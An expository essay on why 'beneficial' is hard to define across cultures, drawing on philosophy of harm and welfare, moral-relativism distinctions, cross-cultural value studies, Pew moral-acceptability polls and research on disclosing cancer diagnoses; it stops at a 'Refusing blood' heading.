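# Why "beneficial" is hard to define where cultures disagree

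## What it means to call something beneficial

Something is beneficial when it makes someone's life go better. In a wider sense, a law or a medicine is beneficial if it does more good than harm overall to the people it affects. The word is easy to apply to many acts. People almost everywhere agree that curing an illness helps the patient and that deliberately starting an epidemic harms those who catch the disease. The word is harder to apply to acts that one society recommends and another forbids, such as circumcising a boy or keeping a fatal diagnosis from a patient, and to practices such as slavery, which many societies defended and later condemned. What "beneficial" means in such cases is a question for ethics, the study of how people should live and act, and for metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true.

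### Better off than what?

An eight-year-old girl falls from a climbing frame and breaks her forearm. A surgeon puts her under anaesthetic, sets the bone and fits a cast. Almost everyone would call this a benefit to her, meaning that it leaves her better off. That is a comparison, so to assess it we need to know what her condition is being compared with, how it is measured, and over what period.

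Whether surgery benefits a child with a broken forearm is easy to answer if the alternative is no treatment, but much harder if the alternative is a plaster cast alone, because young children's bones straighten as they grow. Perry, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested the second comparison in *Non-surgical casting versus surgical reduction for children*. They randomly assigned 750 British children aged four to ten with badly displaced breaks at the wrist end of the forearm either to have a surgeon realign the bone or to wear a cast with the bone left roughly where it was. Three months later, parents answered questions about how well their child could use the arm, scored on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The surgery group averaged 46.6 and the cast group 44.9, a gap of 1.64 points after statistical adjustment. The gap was 0.47 points at six months and 0.41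 at twelve, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

So on that measure, the operation helped the average child a little at three months and had no detectable benefit at a year. Other measures favoured different treatments. Parents rated the look of the arm about 7 points in 100 higher after surgery, even at twelve months. In the first eight weeks, six of the children who had surgery got wound infections and five had problems with scars, while none of those treated with a cast alone had either. But nine children broke the bone again after a cast, compared with four after surgery. A parent who worries about a crooked wrist and a parent who dreads the anaesthetic could accept all these numbers and still choose differently. In fact, 246 families declined to join the trial because they already had a preference, 155 for surgery and 91 for the cast.

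### Good for her, good for everyone, and permitted

The claim that the operation benefits the girl is about her welfare, or well-being, which means how well her life is going for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts this with moral goodness. Giving money to a charity may be morally good, and good for the people the charity helps, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver.

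The wider use of "beneficial" requires adding up effects on different people. Its best-known philosophical form is John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, judges an act by its total good and bad effects on the welfare of everyone it touches. In the case of the wrist operation, Perry and colleagues found that surgery cost the public health and care services £1,665 more per child than a cast, and gained the child 0.023 of a quality-adjusted life-year, a unit equal to one year in full health. That is roughly £72,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, well above the £20,000 and £30,000 thresholds they used to judge value for money. Because the money spent on surgery is not available for other patients, the operation can be slightly good for the girl and bad on balance for all the people who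 depend on the same budget.

Whether an act is beneficial is a separate question from whether it is morally permitted. Mill thought the sum of benefits and harms settled whether an act was permitted. Many philosophers disagree. Cullity, for example, holds in *Beneficence* that people are entitled to decline help they need and to refuse to be used for the welfare of others. On that view, an act can benefit the person and do good on balance, and still be wrong. An act can also harm someone without being wrong. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, describe a student, Al, who needs a letter from his professor naming him the best in his class. He loses it because Jill does better work, which leaves him worse off than he would have been. DeGrazia and Millum accept that Jill has harmed Al and that she may have done nothing wrong.

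### Two accounts of harm

That verdict on Jill rests on a comparative account of harm, in which an act harms someone if and only if it leaves that person worse off than if the act had not taken place. This baseline may differ from the person's condition before the act. DeGrazia and Millum give the case of a sick child whose pharmacist carelessly supplies only part of the prescribed dose. The child improves, but the mistake still harms her because she would have improved more on the full dose.

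On a non-comparative account, to harm someone is to put them in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or bodily damage, whatever the alternative was. The two accounts differ on whether a rescuer who breaks someone's arm while saving her life has harmed her. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the break is not genuinely harmful, because the benefit of being rescued outweighs it. In Seana Shiffrin's version, described in the Pomona College course notes *Wrongful life lawsuits*, someone breaks your arm while dragging you from a burning car, and the broken arm is a harm inflicted to prevent a greater one. We can praise the rescuer on either account. But if every cut into a body is a harm, then every cut needs a justification, even one that leaves the patient better off. On the comparative account, a cut that leaves her better off overall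 does not harm her.

Cases of creation support the non-comparative account. Suppose parents conceive a child with a genetic condition that causes her great pain. Many people feel that the parents have harmed her, even though she would not otherwise have existed and so cannot be compared with a better-off version of herself. DeGrazia and Millum deny that the parents harm the child, and they admit that their account has some counterintuitive results. Their main argument against the non-comparative account concerns death. Leaving aside any afterlife, a dead person is not in any state, so she is not in a bad one. A definition may list early death among the harms, but that does not explain why it belongs there. On the comparative account, death harms a person by taking away the worthwhile life she would have gone on to live. This explanation is a good reason to prefer the comparative account in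 medicine and war, where the harm in question is often death.

### Three theories of welfare

"Worse off" still needs a content, and philosophers usually sort the proposals into three groups.

Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, anything else, including health, money or success, benefits a person only by giving her more pleasure or less pain.

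According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. More careful versions give priority to her desires about her life as a whole, or count only the desires she would keep if she knew the relevant facts.

According to objective list theories, certain things make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on most lists, and some philosophers add autonomy, which means running one's life by one's own judgement.

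Suppose a man of sixty has gangrene in his foot. If surgeons amputate, he will probably live another ten years and walk with an artificial leg. If they don't, he will die within weeks. He is lucid and refuses the operation. Would the amputation benefit him?

A hedonist has to estimate what those ten years would feel like. If they would contain more enjoyment than suffering, the operation benefits the patient, and his refusal matters only as evidence of how miserable he might be.

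A desire theorist starts with the man's refusal but can discount it if it rests on a mistake, such as a belief that he would never leave his bed again. DeGrazia (2020), in *Value Theory, Beneficence, and Medical Decision-Making*, discusses a more extreme patient, who asks a doctor to amputate a healthy arm because it is "filled with evil". Johan Bester, to whom he was replying, thought that a theory based on the patient's own attitudes would have to count that amputation as good for her. DeGrazia answers that the wish depends on a delusion, and that a sensible theory of this kind also takes account of how the patient would later fare by her own values. But if the man with gangrene has met people who walk on artificial legs, understands what his life would be like, and would still rather die than lose the foot, the operation probably does not benefit him on the desire theory.

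An objective list theorist will conclude that the operation benefits the patient, even though he doesn't want it, because it would give him ten more years with friends and grandchildren. But if autonomy is also on the list, forcing the operation on him takes away one good to provide others, and the list alone gives no way to weigh them against each other.

Neither verdict implies that the surgeon may operate against his will. The same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can believe that the man is making a terrible mistake about his own good and also that nobody may overrule him.

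None of the theories has won general agreement, and each faces a familiar objection. Cullity imagines being happy because he falsely believes that his children are flourishing. He would be badly off despite feeling fine, which hedonism has trouble explaining. Against desire theories, he argues that people mostly want things because they see something good in them, so wanting them can hardly be what makes them good. If a strange psychological change made him want his children to languish, that would not make their languishing good for him. Critics call objective-list theories élitist because they imply that a thing can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it, though one reply is that an élitist theory can still be true.

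The dispute hardly matters for the girl with the broken arm, because freedom from pain and a working hand are useful in almost any life. DeGrazia calls such goods all-purpose means and notes that both sides agree they promote well-being. This largely explains why some cases are clear, meaning that nearly everyone who understands the act judges it the same way. People can agree about these cases without first agreeing on a theory of welfare.

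### Borderline cases and contested cases

A series of operations might begin with setting a forearm that would otherwise heal crooked and stiff. The second operation sets a wrist that would have straightened by itself within a year or two. The third removes a scar that pulls when the patient moves, and the fourth removes one that affects only the patient's appearance. The fifth reshapes a nose that its owner has disliked since school. The last alters a healthy face to follow this year's fashion, and the patient may regret it next year if the fashion changes.

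A careful person who knows all the medical facts would readily call the first of these operations beneficial. Further along the series, she would reach operations about which she had no answer, and no further X-ray or interview would give her one. These are borderline cases, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for a single speaker (philosophers disagree about whether a sharp but unknowable line runs through such a series). The wrist trial had a problem of this kind in deciding how big an improvement must be to count. Published studies of similar scales put the smallest important difference at about 3 to 4 points. The families who advised Perry and colleagues wanted about 5 points before they would think an operation justified, and the researchers halved that to 2.5 for their main statistical test. There are reasons for each figure, but somebody still had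 to choose one.

The fashionable operation may raise a different difficulty. One person finds it plainly beneficial because the patient saved up for it, she is delighted, and people treat her better, while another finds it plainly harmful because she has taken on pain and risk to satisfy a standard that should never have had power over her. This is a contested case, an act that some people find clearly beneficial or acceptable and others find clearly harmful or wrong.

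The difference between borderline and contested cases matters to anyone writing a definition. A hospital can settle borderline cases of scar removal by paying for the removal of scars above a certain length. Nobody has to give up a conviction, because nobody had one about exactly where the line should fall. Setting a cutoff fails in a contested case because each side already believes it knows whether the act is beneficial. The same operation can also be contested between two people and borderline for a third, who sees merit in both views.

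Some contested cases depend on non-moral facts, which people can settle without making a moral judgement, such as a death rate or the proportion of bent wrists that straighten unaided. Two doctors who disagree about operating on wrists may want the same thing for the child, and a good trial can resolve their disagreement. Facts might not settle a dispute over the fashionable operation. If most patients were still pleased ten years later, the defender would feel vindicated, but the critic could reply that people grow used to bad standards. Societies too can share a value and apply it differently because their circumstances differ. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, presents this explanation and a relativist's reply that it fits some moral disagreements but cannot account for others, such as those over eating animals or the moral status of a foetus.

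### Three kinds of relativism

People who notice how much moral judgements vary often conclude that morality is "relative". The word covers at least three separate claims.

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies differ in their basic moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives a stronger version, which adds that the disagreements are much more significant than whatever agreement exists. The evidence for or against either version comes from anthropology, history and surveys.

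Metaethical relativism is the view that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the standards of some group or person. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" might be true relative to one society and false relative to another. The opposing view, moral realism, is that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

Normative relativism is a claim about how people should act. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) defines it as the doctrine that it is wrong to pass judgement on, or interfere with, the practices of people who have adopted a different morality. A milder version requires only tolerance where argument cannot settle the disagreement.

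A person can hold one of these claims without the others. An anthropologist can find that two peoples disagree deeply about polygamy and still think one of them is mistaken. A realist can favour leaving other societies alone because interference tends to go badly. Even a metaethical relativist can consistently interfere if her own society's standards require it. According to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think it is a mistake to infer a duty of tolerance from relativism about facts or truth.

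## How much moral judgement is shared across countries

Two bodies of evidence bear on descriptive relativism. Anthropologists have recorded what people in hundreds of societies praise and condemn, and other researchers have searched these records for values found everywhere and seen a good deal of agreement. Polling organisations have asked people in dozens of countries about particular acts, and the results differ between countries by as much as 91 percentage points.

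### Seven kinds of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) test their theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems people face when they can gain by cooperating. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping relatives, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting other people's property. A society that thought one of these was bad would count against the theory.

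They looked for such a society in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of a people's way of life. They sampled 60 societies from around the world, including the Maasai, the Hopi and the Highland Scots. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, including work by a trained ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. They searched by subject heading and keyword and found 3,460 paragraphs about morality.

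Curry and Mullins each read every paragraph and marked whether it showed people treating any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. At first the two sets of codes agreed only moderately. They hardly agreed at all on dividing disputed goods, because the third coder had counted every kind of sharing. The coders then resolved all their differences through discussion.

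People approved of the cooperative behaviour in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by anyone. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people approved of respect for property.

Some of the seven values appeared much more often than others. The coders found approval of respecting property in 90% of the societies, of helping relatives in 78%, of helping the group in 73%, of reciprocity in 72%, of deference in 58%, of bravery in 53%, and of dividing disputed goods in only 15%. These gaps probably come more from what the books recorded than from what people valued. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values. The coders also used a narrow definition of fair division.

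The coding rules also made approval easy to find, because a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Ethnographers may also be more likely to record what a people praises. Still, the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph showed approval at all, and one coder never saw approval where another saw disapproval. If many societies despised people who helped their relatives, some of the 603 sources would probably have mentioned it. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists other weaknesses of studies that use coded ethnographies, including missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. Missing data affects the percentages more than the general direction of the result, but it could also hide a counterexample.

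### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to all 256 societies for which the archive had paragraphs indexed under ethics, a total of 9,653 paragraphs. They drew up a list of words for each of the seven values, such as "alliance" for group loyalty, "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness. They used a program, rather than hand coding, to calculate what percentage of the words in each paragraph came from each list. The percentages varied only slightly between regions of the world, and between peoples who lived by farming, herding or hunting. By the program's count, group loyalty appeared in 90% of the societies and fairness, the rarest value, in 47%.

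Those figures are too high, as Alfano and colleagues found when they compared the program's results with the earlier hand coding. The human coders had marked 138 paragraphs for family values. The program found 110 of these but also flagged 469 that the coders had not marked. It found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, compared with 15% for the coders. The researchers argue that the program overcounts by roughly the same amount everywhere, so the true frequencies in the 196 additional societies are probably close to those in the first 60. This is reasonable, but the word count adds less evidence than the increase from 60 to 256 societies suggests, because a paragraph containing a listed word, such as "clan" or "nanna" for family, may record approval, disapproval or neither.

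When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples as well as confirmations. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Pashtun families encouraged their children to steal from other houses and regarded success as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting, and their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as competition between values, as when people admire a thief's daring more than they mind the theft. That explanation works well for the cattle thieves but less well for the !Kung, who seem not to admire bravery in a fight.

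### Shared values, different priorities

Confucius said that a son whose father has stolen a sheep should not report him to the authorities. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with his father's wishes. Wong cites both in a comment published with the study by Curry and colleagues. The two philosophers disagree about which duty should give way, but both presumably thought that sons owe their fathers loyalty and that stealing is wrong, so a coder looking for those two values would find both in each philosopher.

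Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only whether a value was present in a society, and could not measure how strongly people held it or what they did when it clashed with another. They had the impression that priorities varied. Family seemed to come before the group in some societies and after it in others, and some peoples insisted on revenge where others would give it up to preserve solidarity. They found 18 cases in which the texts described two of the seven values in conflict without treating either as bad. In half of these, helping one's family conflicted with helping one's group.

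There is also some evidence that people in different countries agree about priorities. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' paper lists an older survey in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated the seriousness of various antisocial offences. They generally agreed on how far to tolerate each act, how much to punish it, and how the offences ranked. But ranking two crimes does not require choosing between two duties, as the son of the sheep thief has to.

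A shared value can also cover very different rules. Curry and colleagues found respect for property in nearly every society, but also considerable variation in who could own things and what they could own, which in some places included other people. A society that condemned anyone who helped a slave to escape could therefore count as respecting property. People can likewise disagree about what is fair. In another comment on the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other before dividing the money. The player who had done more thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the player who had done less preferred an equal one.

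People who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about how much the wrongdoer's intentions matter. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) studied 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and two were Western, one in Los Angeles and one in rural Ukraine. Participants heard stories in which someone committed an act such as theft or poisoning, either deliberately or by accident, and judged how bad the act was. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied widely. Intentions mattered most in the two Western societies and made little difference on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Two communities that both condemn theft could therefore judge someone who took another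 person's bag by mistake quite differently.

### Nine behaviours in 25 countries

Polls about specific acts find much larger differences. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and surveyed Americans separately that March and May. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Interviewers phoned people in 13 of the countries and met them in person in ten, while Australians and most Americans answered online. Respondents said whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

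The table shows the lowest and highest national share of adults who called each behaviour unacceptable. The median is the share in the middle country when countries are ranked by this share.

| Behaviour | Lowest share | Median | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 53% (France) | 77% | 92% (Indonesia, Turkey) |
| Using marijuana | 19% (Canada) | 52% | 91% (Indonesia) |
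| Gambling | 27% (Canada) | 49% | 89% (Indonesia) |
| Viewing pornography (not asked in India) | 20% (Japan) | 49% | 85% (Indonesia, Nigeria) |
| Having an abortion | 5% (Sweden) | 32% | 93% (Indonesia) |
| Homosexuality | 5% (Germany, Sweden) | 28% | 96% (Nigeria) |
| Drinking alcohol | 7% (Australia, Sweden) | 24% | 83% (Indonesia) |
| Getting a divorce | 4% (Sweden) | 12% | 65% (India) |
| Using contraceptives | 1% (Sweden) | 8% | 48% (India) |

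Countries agree most about affairs and contraceptives. More than half of adults in every country object to affairs, and no country has a majority that objects to contraceptives. For each of the other seven behaviours, a majority objects in at least one country while fewer than three in ten object in another. For example, only 5% of Swedes call abortion unacceptable, while only 6% of Indonesians call it acceptable or say that it is not a moral issue.

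These gaps are so large partly because of the acts the pollsters chose. In *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, Evans and Corichi (2026) report on 15 behaviours that Pew asked about in the United States, including all nine from the international survey. They explain that Pew wanted acts that people debate, so it left out those that nearly everyone would condemn, such as murder and stealing, or accept, such as asking for directions. Curry and colleagues did the opposite, choosing seven behaviours that their theory predicted everyone would approve of. We therefore can't use either study to estimate what proportion of moral judgements people share. Nobody has a complete list of moral judgements from which to draw a fair sample, and it is not obvious how to count them. This is a problem for the stronger version of descriptive relativism, which says that moral disagreement is much more significant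 than agreement.

The two studies also cover different parts of morality. Most of the acts in Pew's survey concern sex, marriage, reproduction or intoxicants, and the theory of cooperation has trouble explaining moral judgements about some of these. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in his comment on Curry and colleagues that people everywhere have moral views about sex, and that outrage at bestiality is hardly a complaint about someone's failure to cooperate. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that researchers still understand sexual morality poorly, and that much of it may turn out to serve cooperation. Perhaps people agree most about how members of a group should treat one another, and least about what individuals do with their own bodies. That would fit the results of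 both studies, but neither tested it.

### Acts that may not be moral issues at all

Pew's third answer, "not a moral issue", lets people reject the question. Someone who thinks drinking wine is a matter of taste, like drinking tea, can choose it. Someone who sees alcohol as a moral question, but thinks drinking is permissible, can call it acceptable. The table does not show this difference. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 7% of adults in both Sweden and Australia call drinking unacceptable. But 64% of Swedes say it is acceptable and 26% say it is not a moral issue, while Australians divide almost evenly, at 45% and 48%. It is hard to know whether Swedes and Australians think differently about alcohol or just understand the question differently.

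The survey measures judgements about what is permissible, so it is only indirect evidence about what people think makes a life go better. Someone could give either answer without thinking that drinking is beneficial, since they can believe both that alcohol shortens lives and that adults are entitled to drink it.

Gallup, another American polling company, has asked Americans every year since 2001 whether they consider a list of behaviours, now 20 of them, morally acceptable or morally wrong, with no third option. In its 2026 poll, reported in *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, 74% called divorce acceptable. A year earlier, only 31% of Americans had told Pew that divorce was morally acceptable, but another 45% had said it was not a moral issue, for a total of 76%. Apparently most people who would choose "not a moral issue" say "acceptable" when that option is missing. Anyone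 who compared Gallup's 74% with Pew's 31% would wrongly conclude that American opinion had changed enormously within a year.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias examined where people draw the boundary of morality in *Affect, culture, and morality, or is it wrong to eat your dog?* (1993). They told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but harmless acts. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her toilet with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The researchers interviewed richer and poorer people in each country and asked, among other things, whether the act harmed anyone and whether somebody should stop or punish the person who did it.

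Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of custom or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought they were morally wrong. Among those who condemned the acts, emotional reactions predicted judgements better than beliefs about harm did. A definition of "beneficial" that counts only effects on people's welfare will fit the way the students thought about the flag but leave out most of what the other participants objected to.

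### Divorce, 2013 to 2025

Judgements also change within a country. Pew Research Center asked about several of the same behaviours in 22 countries in both 2013 and 2025. In half of those countries, adults became less likely to call divorce unacceptable. The largest change was in Kenya, where the share fell from 59% to 30%. In Indonesia and Mexico it fell by about ten points.

Half of the countries compared have become more permissive about divorce, but in India the share of people who think it wrong rose from 53% to 65%, largely because more women came to think so. So countries are not all moving towards the same view. A definition of "beneficial" based on majority opinion would have given a different answer on divorce in Kenya within twelve years.

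### How far to trust the comparisons

All the highest figures in the table come from countries where interviewers met people face to face, and all the lowest from countries where people answered by telephone or online. People sometimes give the answer they think is respectable, and may do so more often when the interviewer is in the room, so the method could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Argentines also answered face to face, but only 4% of them objected to contraceptives and 12% to divorce. South Koreans answered by telephone, yet 80% of them objected to marijuana.

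Changes of method also make trends harder to interpret. Pew has moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews in Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland, and from telephone to mainly online surveys in Australia and the United States. It advises caution when comparing results across such changes. Pew does not list Kenya or India, which had the most striking shifts on divorce, among the countries where its method changed.

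Wording also makes answers hard to compare across countries. The American version of the question used "morally wrong" where the others used "morally unacceptable", and a translated phrase may be harsher in one language than in another. People may also imagine different acts. Asked about abortion, one person may think of a woman whose life is in danger, and another of a woman who does not want a third child. In most countries, interviewers recorded "depends on the situation" if people volunteered it, as 26% of Israelis and 20% of Poles did on abortion. The American and Australian surveys did not include that answer.

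People within a country can also disagree sharply. In Nigeria, 56% of adults call drinking alcohol unacceptable, but the share is 82% among Muslims and 42% among Christians. People of the same religion also differ between countries. Among Muslims, 93% in Indonesia call abortion unacceptable, compared with 33% in Israel, where another 38% say that it depends on the situation. In the United States, Evans and Corichi found that 78% of white evangelical Protestants think abortion is wrong, compared with 11% of atheists. That 67-point gap is about three-quarters as large as the gap between Indonesia and Sweden.

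## Medical treatment, from telling the diagnosis to helping a patient die

DeGrazia and Millum describe a hypothetical patient, Suraj, who is unconscious and will lose his leg to an infection in his toe unless a surgeon removes the toe. They think the surgeon should operate, barring very unusual circumstances. Probably few people in any country would disagree.

The judgement is easy because we assume that Suraj wants to live and to keep his leg, that the operation will work, and that it won't ruin his family financially or use up medicine that somebody else needs. Most treatment of illness is like this, so curing the sick is a good example of a benefit. When one of these conditions fails, people who agree about Suraj may disagree about whether treatment is beneficial.

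Families who know that medicine cannot save a patient can still reach opposite decisions about what to do for him. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients at five hospitals in Jiangsu, a rich coastal province of China. One relative's father had less than three months to live and no prospect of a cure. The treatment was enormously expensive and there were children to support, but a sister insisted on continuing, and the father never learned what the doctors had said. In another family, whose father had advanced liver cancer, a brother asked whether they should tell their father everything and follow his wishes. They took him home for the New Year, told him gradually and never returned to the hospital, though the relative who described this had worried that giving up so early would be unfilial.

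### Who should hear the diagnosis

In 1961, 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) cite these figures in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*. They noted that most writers on the subject treated the change as simple progress, and wanted to find out whether Americans of different backgrounds agreed.

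They interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Each interviewer had the same background as the respondent, and all the Korean Americans and Mexican Americans chose to speak their native language. Respondents heard about a patient whose cancer had spread and, in the doctor's opinion, could not be cured. The interviewers asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, and whether the doctor should say that the patient would probably die. Later in the story, the patient became very ill, and a machine could prolong life for a little while but not cure the patient. The interviewers asked who should decide whether to use it.

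| Share who thought that | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| the doctor should tell the patient that death is likely | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| the patient should decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90% of each group thought that the family should hear both the diagnosis and the prognosis (the likely course of the disease), but the groups disagreed about whether the patient should hear them too. Among Korean Americans, 57% wanted the family to decide about life support, as did 45% of Mexican Americans. Blackhall and colleagues call this a family-centred model of decision making, in which relatives alone receive the bad news and make the hard choices, whereas under patient autonomy the patient does both.

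Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income, age or religion did, but people within each group still often disagreed. Among Korean Americans, only 25% of those over 80 wanted the patient to know the diagnosis, compared with 52% of younger ones. Among European Americans, 81% of Protestants but only 52% of Jews thought the doctor should tell a patient that death was likely, so the Jewish respondents were closer to the Mexican Americans than to the Protestants. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely to favour telling the diagnosis (83% compared with 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support.

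The respondents were elderly volunteers from one city, chosen to fill quotas, so the percentages may not hold for anybody else. They were also answering about an imaginary patient, and people may want something different for themselves. A follow-up article from the same project, *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics*, examines why the Korean Americans mostly disliked the idea of life-sustaining machines for themselves but approved of them in general. An interview with a 79-year-old respondent suggested an explanation. Elderly Korean Americans expected families to shield a dying relative from the truth and do everything to keep that relative alive. On this account, approving of the machines in general meant approving of what a good family does for someone else.

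### Is it better for patients not to know?

Families who conceal a diagnosis usually say they are protecting the patient. Blackhall and colleagues mention reports of Chinese and Ethiopian families who thought the truth would harm patients by making them lose hope. They also cite an Italian oncologist who described autonomy as isolating and burdensome for people too sick and too ignorant about their condition to make meaningful choices. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* also reports a belief that distress might hasten the patient's death.

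These are partly claims about non-moral facts, and the available evidence mostly counts against them. The same review cites evidence that telling patients their diagnosis might not reduce their quality of life. According to *Chinese medical teachers' cultural attitudes influence palliative care education*, Chinese patients who are not clearly aware of their diagnosis and prognosis are more anxious and have more trouble talking to their families than those who are. But that comparison can mislead because families choose whom to tell. One participant in Hu and colleagues' study kept the diagnosis from a mother who already had mild depression. If many families do the same, the patients who don't know will be more anxious than the others even if not knowing does them no harm.

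Concealment also often fails. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* summarises a Chinese study of people with cancers of the mouth and jaw. Of the 97 who knew their diagnosis, 20 had heard it from a doctor and 17 from relatives. The other 60 had found out for themselves, for instance by reading their records or noticing that their relatives behaved differently. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* explains that some patients who work out the truth pretend not to know, because they don't want to upset relatives who are trying to be kind. Patients and relatives then can't talk about a diagnosis they all know.

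Hu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which about 90% of Chinese cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while 50% of relatives chose to conceal it. The two percentages come from different sets of studies, and the second is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 33% to 67%. Still, the gap is large enough to undermine the common claim that "Chinese culture" favours concealment, because people who make it take the relatives' side in a disagreement between Chinese people.

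Chinese scholars disagree about the tradition as well. Some argue that Confucian ideas of mutual dependence give the family authority to protect the patient's interests. Others argue that Confucianism values truthfulness highly, so doctors should tell the patient. Doctors often follow a practice they don't favour. In a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, which Hu and colleagues cite, 70.5% supported telling patients directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family. This may be partly because they fear conflict with relatives. A doctor quoted in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities*, a study from northern China, would ask the patient to sit out of earshot while he talked to the family.

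The relatives in Jiangsu rarely kept to one decision about what to tell the patient. They called a tumour "just a lump" and described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. They said more if the treatment went well or the patient grew suspicious. One relative waited until their mother's symptoms were under control, then asked her hypothetically whether she could accept a short life. She joked that of course she could, since otherwise the earth would be too crowded to live on, and she then learned the rest in stages. A yes-or-no survey question about "telling the patient" does not record these partial and changing disclosures.

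### How Japan changed its practice

Until the 1980s, Japanese doctors routinely withheld cancer diagnoses and much other information from their patients. *Cultural context in medical ethics* says this went unquestioned, and argues that withholding a diagnosis may be ethical in such a setting. It contrasts this with Japanese doctors' experiments on people during the Second World War, which were designed to harm their subjects and were wrong whatever the culture.

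People there were already changing their minds. Elwyn, Fetters and colleagues (1998) surveyed 77 doctors at a private hospital in rural Japan and found that 40% usually told patients they had cancer, compared with 13% in a Japanese study from 1991. The two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence of how fast the change happened. Courts were moving in the same direction. They had left disclosure to the doctor's discretion, but *Cancer Disclosure from Recent Medical Malpractice Cases in Japan* (Takanami, 2002) describes how later rulings narrowed that discretion by requiring doctors to find out whether the patient wanted to know.

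Practice changed more slowly than opinion. *Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients* cites one survey in which more than 80% of patients wanted the true diagnosis, and a national study in which only 46% of terminal cancer patients had been told theirs. According to *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, doctors who had started to name the disease often still withheld the prognosis, especially if the disease was incurable. Ko Kawagoe, a Tokyo doctor interviewed in The Japan Times' *Japan's take on the issue of diagnosis* (2005), told families first and respected their wish if they didn't want the patient told. He also warned them that a patient who wasn't told might become depressed and distrustful, and he would not lie to a patient who asked. He thought Americans regarded knowing the truth as "my decision", while in Japan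 it was more "our decision".

Italian patients seem to want something in between. In *Italian onco-haematological patients' preferences in bad news communication*, a large majority of people with blood cancers had chosen to know the truth about their own illness. But when asked how doctors should behave in general, they were split between full disclosure and telling each patient the truth in a personalised way.

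Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to hear the facts and make the decisions themselves or leave both to their family. Someone who chooses the family is still exercising autonomy. Forcing the facts on her because autonomy is good for people would be a new version of "doctor knows best". This seems right to me, but the doctor has to ask early. If the doctor waits until the scan is back to ask whether the patient would like to hear bad news, the patient can guess that the news is bad.

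### Refusing blood

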